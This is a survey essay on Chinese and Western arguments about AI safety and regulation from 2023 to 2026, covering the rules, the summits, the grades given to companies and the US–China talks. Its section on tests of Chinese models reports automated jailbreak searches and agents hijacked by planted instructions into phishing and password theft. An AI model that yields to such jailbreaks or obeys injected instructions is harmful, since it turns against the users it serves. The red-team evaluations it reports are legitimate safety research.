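Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security had made nearly the opposite case in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs in May 2023. They began with Chernobyl, where the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War happened at an obscure power station rather than in the feared nuclear exchange between the superpowers. They blamed a flawed design, operators' mistakes and "authoritarian crisis bungling". They saw similar conditions in China: a relaxed attitude to technological risk, a government in a hurry to lead, and a poor record of handling emergencies.

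Regulations alone don't answer this argument. The Soviet Union had nuclear safety rules too, but what matters in an accident is whether an engineer can report bad news and whether officials act on it. In the early weeks of Covid-19, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a new illness. An AI company that finds a dangerous fault in a model Beijing has praised might have similar reasons to keep quiet. The argument was weak in 2023 because it rested on analogy, since China had not had an AI disaster, and because competing American companies also have reasons to hide faults. It could also be used to support restricting China's access to chips, which many in Washington already favoured. According to the headline of an *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that August, such restrictions might make an AI disaster less likely.

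Lao Mein, a pseudonymous writer in China, was also sceptical in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2023. The post mocked Western readers who took a new Chinese AI guideline as a sign that Beijing might agree to limit AI. Lao Mein called the guideline a "PR statement" and argued that even strictly enforced rules on data and training would be little evidence of such willingness, just as rules for nuclear power stations don't show that a country will give up its warheads. Lao Mein also wrote that, after more than five years of efforts to build a Chinese AI safety community, "I see no field". The writer knew of one significant organisation, Anyuan, and one group doing technical research, funded by its founder.

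One reader complained that the post contained almost no evidence, and it cited no Chinese sources. The writer also looked mostly for people connected to Western AI safety circles, a limitation shared by Ding's 2018 counts. But the claim about how little technical work existed was specific, and nobody in the discussion named a second group. The writer's colleagues did not deny the risk, but they went back to their tasks after saying that it was interesting and that they might work on it for good pay.

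The most common objection was that the rules mainly controlled speech. CNAS's *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* had raised the subject in March 2023, and Sheehan himself considered information control the overriding goal. The best evidence is that companies must register a chatbot that could sway public opinion but may not have to register a program that a hospital uses internally to choose treatments. European lawmakers, by contrast, put the heaviest duties on AI used in areas such as medical devices, hiring, credit and policing.

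China's AI rules seem to serve mainly, but not only, to protect the Party's hold on power. Of the 31 risks on TC260's list, eight are violations of core socialist values, and these include terrorism and pornography as well as subversion. Nine concern discrimination, seven concern personal rights and health, five concern business conduct, and two concern accuracy and reliability. Delivery workers and people whose faces appear in deepfakes also gained protections that have little to do with keeping the Party in power.

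### How far "more regulation" goes

By 2023, the existence of China's AI rules was no longer in dispute, but whether they bound the state was a separate question. The privacy law covers government bodies, but they need not notify people when doing so would impede their duties, and the usual penalty for a violation is an order from a superior or discipline for staff. The algorithm and chatbot rules apply to companies and other service providers, and none of the four sets of rules would have stopped the surveillance in Xinjiang.

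Enforcement is harder to judge. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), partly under the privacy law. Companies also had to file a chatbot before launching it, which gave officials leverage over every company that wanted to offer one. But the recommendation rules capped fines at 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for ByteDance, and companies assessed themselves. Hadfield and Clark cite the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's view that Chinese AI regulation tries to appease industry and gives the public few real protections. The softening of the April draft supports at least her first point.

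China's rules barely covered catastrophic risk. TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans or copy and modify itself, and to consider whether it could help people write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or threshold for these risks, so a company could pass every numerical test in the standard without checking whether its model could help make a pathogen. The American order covered pathogens and set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but no general-purpose model was then known to have reached the threshold for general-purpose models.

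### Bletchley and the turn to catastrophic risk

On 1 November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, alongside the United States, the European Union and others. It was represented by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher. The declaration dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and warned of misuse and of "unintended issues of control". China's signature counted against the view that Beijing cared only about censorship.

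Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, warned against reading too much into China's signature. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often worried about being excluded from international rule-making, which was reason enough to attend. He found better evidence of changing views in what Chinese scientists had been saying at home. In 2021 Gao Wen, who ran a major AI laboratory and had briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper arguing that an AI able to keep improving itself would cause catastrophe by default. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. Scientists of this rank sit on Chinese government advisory bodies, and Sheehan thought they often had more influence on policy than their American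 counterparts.

Shortly before Bletchley, Concordia AI published its first "State of AI Safety in China" report, covering Chinese research, expert opinion, company practice and government policy for English-speaking readers. Concordia is the English name of Anyuan, the one organisation that Lao Mein had considered significant. A second edition followed in spring 2024. That May, in Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng said that after ChatGPT "some influential voices" had argued that China did not care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them. The podcast's introduction described Chinese work on AI safety as much more advanced than people generally appreciated. Concordia promotes such work and had an interest in showing that it was going well, but it gave foreigners Chinese evidence they could check.

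Statements of concern about AI safety were easier to find than safeguards. Wasil and Durgin collected warnings from officials and experts in China and the United States, and found that people in both countries feared AI that could copy itself or escape human control. Because they looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks, their collection cannot show how common these fears were. Sheehan noted that most Chinese safety research came from universities, with relatively little from the leading companies. In Seoul in May 2024, however, Zhipu AI became the first Chinese company to sign a set of international safety commitments.

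In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in a major policy document, the decision of the Third Plenum. The word for "safety" was again *anquan*, and Sheehan inferred its meaning from the surrounding text. The sentence followed passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biological hazards, while online content had a separate section. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, though an official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy but not the extreme risks that worried Western researchers.

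Sheehan also quoted an old Party saying that remained popular among policy advisers: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." He suggested watching whether China would create a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up to test advanced models. China had not announced one by August 2024. The body that appeared in 2025 was a coalition of existing Chinese institutions, and the Carnegie Endowment describes its exact relationship with the government as unclear.

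## Arguments since DeepSeek, 2025–2026

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that three to five American companies, and now one Chinese company, could make models at or near the frontier. In mid-2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding had reported that Chinese models were at least two or three years behind American ones.

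R1 was also an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. China's chatbot rules cover services for the Chinese public and do not apply to copies of R1 run in the United States. Westerners had argued mostly about China's laws and police, but now that their own companies wanted to use a Chinese model, they began to test how it behaved.

### Tests of Chinese models

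The first widely reported test came eleven days after the release. Researchers at Cisco, an American network equipment company, and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They ran a program that searches for a "jailbreak", a wording that gets the model to comply. The program found a jailbreak for every request, and the assessment cost less than $50.

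R1's 100 percent figure looks less damning beside the other models' results. The same method worked on o1 26 percent of the time and on the remaining models between 36 and 96 percent, according to SecurityWeek. The highest of these rates was for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, which blocked only two more requests than R1. The method worked 86 percent of the time on GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have compromised its safeguards, but a comparison of finished models can't show whether training was the cause. One reader commented that DeepSeek had probably put little effort into safeguards, which seems at least as likely.

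Anthropic tests whether models will give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. In his ChinaTalk interview that February, Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done worse on these tests than any other the company had tested, with no blocks at all. He also said he did not think current models were dangerous in this way yet. Anthropic did not publish the prompts or scores behind his claim, and Amodei was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China at the time.

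The American government ran a larger comparison that September. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) gives three results that bear on safety:

| What CAISI tested | DeepSeek | American models |
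|---|---|---|
| Complying with plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (its most secure model) | 8% |
| Agents obeying planted instructions to abandon the user's task | 12 times as likely (its most secure model) | Baseline |
| Repeating inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | Baseline |

In the second test, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords inside a simulation. The evaluation had a political purpose, since President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered it and his commerce secretary used it to announce that "American AI dominates". But the gap between 94 and 8 percent is too wide to be explained by how the results were presented.

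Open weights alone do not explain that gap. The American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. If all four American models took the jailbreak test and counted equally in the 8 percent average, gpt-oss complied with at most 32 percent of the requests. Nationality doesn't explain much either. When Cisco's researchers tried longer conversations on eight open-weight models in November 2025, the attacks worked about 93 percent of the time on Large 2, from the French company Mistral, and about 26 percent on a small Google model. The Chinese models fell in between. The results seem to depend mostly on how much work each developer puts into refusals. Rankings also depend on the type of attack. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study of closed models, found that single prompts and longer conversations ranked the models differently.

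Censorship is separate from refusing harmful requests. A model can repeat the official line on Taiwan and still help a stranger write malware. China's approval process makes this combination more likely because it sets pass marks for political content but none for help with weapons. Catastrophic risk also depends on ability, since a model that agrees to help make a pathogen is dangerous only if it can give useful help.

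Chinese models have since become more capable. In April 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models, although DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. V4 solved roughly 32 percent of hard hacking challenges, compared with 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers capability and cost but not refusals, so it does not show whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses of 2025.

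By September there was stronger evidence of danger from a different Chinese company. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The developer judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committee, anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. When a model is this capable, openness matters a great deal, whichever country the model comes from, because users can remove its refusal training.

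### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades companies on their published safety practices. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI received Ds, while the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. By December both had risen to a D, the same grade as Meta and xAI.

Companies get marks for publishing documents such as a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The leading American companies had published such frameworks and DeepSeek had not. The institute cautioned that voluntary disclosure is less common in Chinese business and that Chinese companies depend less on self-governance because the state already regulates them. The grades are fair evidence that outsiders know little about what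 DeepSeek tests, but weaker evidence that it tests nothing.

### The case that China takes safety seriously

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, answered the critics in TIME on 13 August 2025 with *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* The article opens with an argument he considered common in American policy and technology circles: "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" He called it wrong and dangerous, and listed what China had done that year. Xi Jinping had warned the Politburo of "unprecedented" risks. The national emergency plan now named AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators had removed more than 3,500 AI products from the market, and China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years.

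These facts show that Chinese officials care about AI risks, but several of the facts concern ordinary risks. The 3,500 products were removed in a campaign against unregistered services and abuses such as cloning people's faces and voices without consent. Tse also wrote that the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. That research is closer to what Western researchers mean by safety, but without the starting number it is unclear how much of it there is.

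On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The non-binding plan called for risk testing, sharing information about threats and wider access to AI for developing countries. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Huawei, had signed a pledge to test their models for safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in the pledge a "surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards, and Jack Clark wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

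The China Media Project disputed this days after the Shanghai announcement. Its researcher, Colville, pointed out that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to standards on AI *anquan* that the authorities released in March 2025. Sample questions written partly by a body that helped draft the standards show what those companies might mean by a safe answer. In them, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and public artwork as a possible form of terrorism. Colville then asked three approved Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models only praised the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's model recommended both government-sponsored programmes and others.

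A few questions put to three chatbots illustrate Colville's argument more than they test it. But his main point, that a Chinese company can sincerely promise "AI safety" and mean political filtering, doesn't depend on them. He does not show that the companies mean only political filtering. He acknowledges that each has its own internal benchmarks, and some Chinese work plainly concerns catastrophic risks. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with warning thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment called the association a significant victory for the Chinese advocates who had long warned of catastrophic risks, but doubted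 how much influence it would have in China.

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published by AI Frontiers in May 2026, provides evidence of what educated Chinese readers hear about AI safety. A research fellow collected 61 mainland Chinese pieces on four Western essays about very powerful AI, including Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". Coverage of that essay and coverage of "AI 2027", another of the four, each probably reached more than a million readers. About 85 percent of the pieces summarised their essay without taking a position on it, and only 43 percent mentioned US–China competition, a central theme of all four essays. One financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that names the Communist Party as a threat.

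The author takes this as a sign of serious engagement, probably combined with self-censorship by editors. But a neutral summary is weak evidence of agreement, and readers of technology news don't decide what DeepSeek releases. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that Chinese developers have never encountered the idea of losing control of AI.

Nobody has measured Western opinion on the question as closely. The nearest equivalent is a 2025 survey in which the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, not all of them Western, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Pew asked only about trust, and people may distrust Chinese regulators while knowing that they have written many rules.

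### New rules in both countries

On the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump took office and repealed Biden's executive order on AI, ending its requirement to report the results of safety tests. Three weeks later, Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. In their speeches that winter, Chinese officials sounded more cautious about AI than American officials did.

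American states moved the other way. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Chinese officials had put such measures only into non-binding guidance. On 11 December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but New York's governor signed a law similar to California's about a week later.

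Competition with China remained the standard objection to federal rules. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity hours before the ceremony, saying "We're leading China" and that he wanted nothing to get in the way. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, with voluntary government testing 30 days before a model's release. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, pointed out that over the previous four years China had imposed the world's most burdensome AI rules and had largely caught up. He acknowledged that some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI. He credits China's success to talent, capital and engineering. "Largely caught up" is generous if CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is right, but his example still refutes the claim that a country can't both regulate AI and compete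 in it.

China kept adding rules. Since June 2025, companies may not make a face scan the only way to verify identity if another method would work. This limits facial recognition, the technology Zuckerberg had raised in 2018. Since September 2025, services must label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 China had strict rules for companion chatbots and the beginnings of safeguards for AI agents. A draft of the companion rules had required a human to take over when a user mentioned suicide.

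China met only part of the 2017 Plan's target for 2025. It had AI regulations and ethical norms by then, but no general AI law. The State Council listed one on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it. In October 2025 the legislature instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Sheehan presents narrow rules as a deliberate method, which officials call "small, fast, flexible". The most doubtful part of the target is the ability to assess and control AI *anquan*, because the compulsory chatbot tests left out the dangers that most worried Amodei.

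### Chinese models inside American companies

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairs found that the models were spreading because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American alternative.

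The House Homeland Security Committee compares the models to Huawei equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, since anyone can rename it and build it into another product. The comparison is weaker on control, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers need not send any data to China. The chairs have stronger evidence on misuse, citing reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026.

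Like Chinese officials who speak of *anquan*, which means both safety and security, the chairs treat the two as one issue. Their report lists dependence on a rival, stolen American technology and removable safeguards as risks of Chinese AI. Only the last is a question of AI safety, and it also applies to American open-weight models.

### Talks, and proposals to slow down

The two governments had meanwhile resumed talks on AI risks, two years after their only official meeting on the subject, in May 2024. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they agreed to a regular dialogue after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and that they had held the first session by late September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel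 for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Sheehan had argued in July for modest aims. He thought binding agreements were probably out of reach, but that each side could learn how the other tests for dangerous abilities. Without that, he wrote, leaders in both countries would assume that the other was sacrificing safety to win.

That assumption recurs in the debate over slowing AI development. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, developers in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states as far as they could verify compliance. He also asked Washington to stop advanced chip sales to China. In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026)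 reported that Beijing had dismissed the plan. In Britain, Leavy (2026) made the opposite complaint in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A six-week delay uses up less than a fifth of an eight-month lead, so Anthropic could take it without any Chinese promise in return. But OpenAI's limits would restrain only the companies that accepted them, so they would hold for long only if Chinese laboratories joined or stayed behind.

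Analysts disagree about whether Chinese companies would stay behind if American ones slowed down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. The House chairs' claim that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models supports this argument. Their warning about Zhipu's hacking ability is evidence against it, because it suggests that the American lead in cybersecurity was already under six months.

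Some Chinese developers reason about the race much as Americans do. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that September that if he slacked off or held up training, other companies would build the same models anyway, so he had "no choice" but to join the arms race. He wanted the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and Anthropic was the company he least wanted to see in control of it. His post went viral in China, and *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates it.
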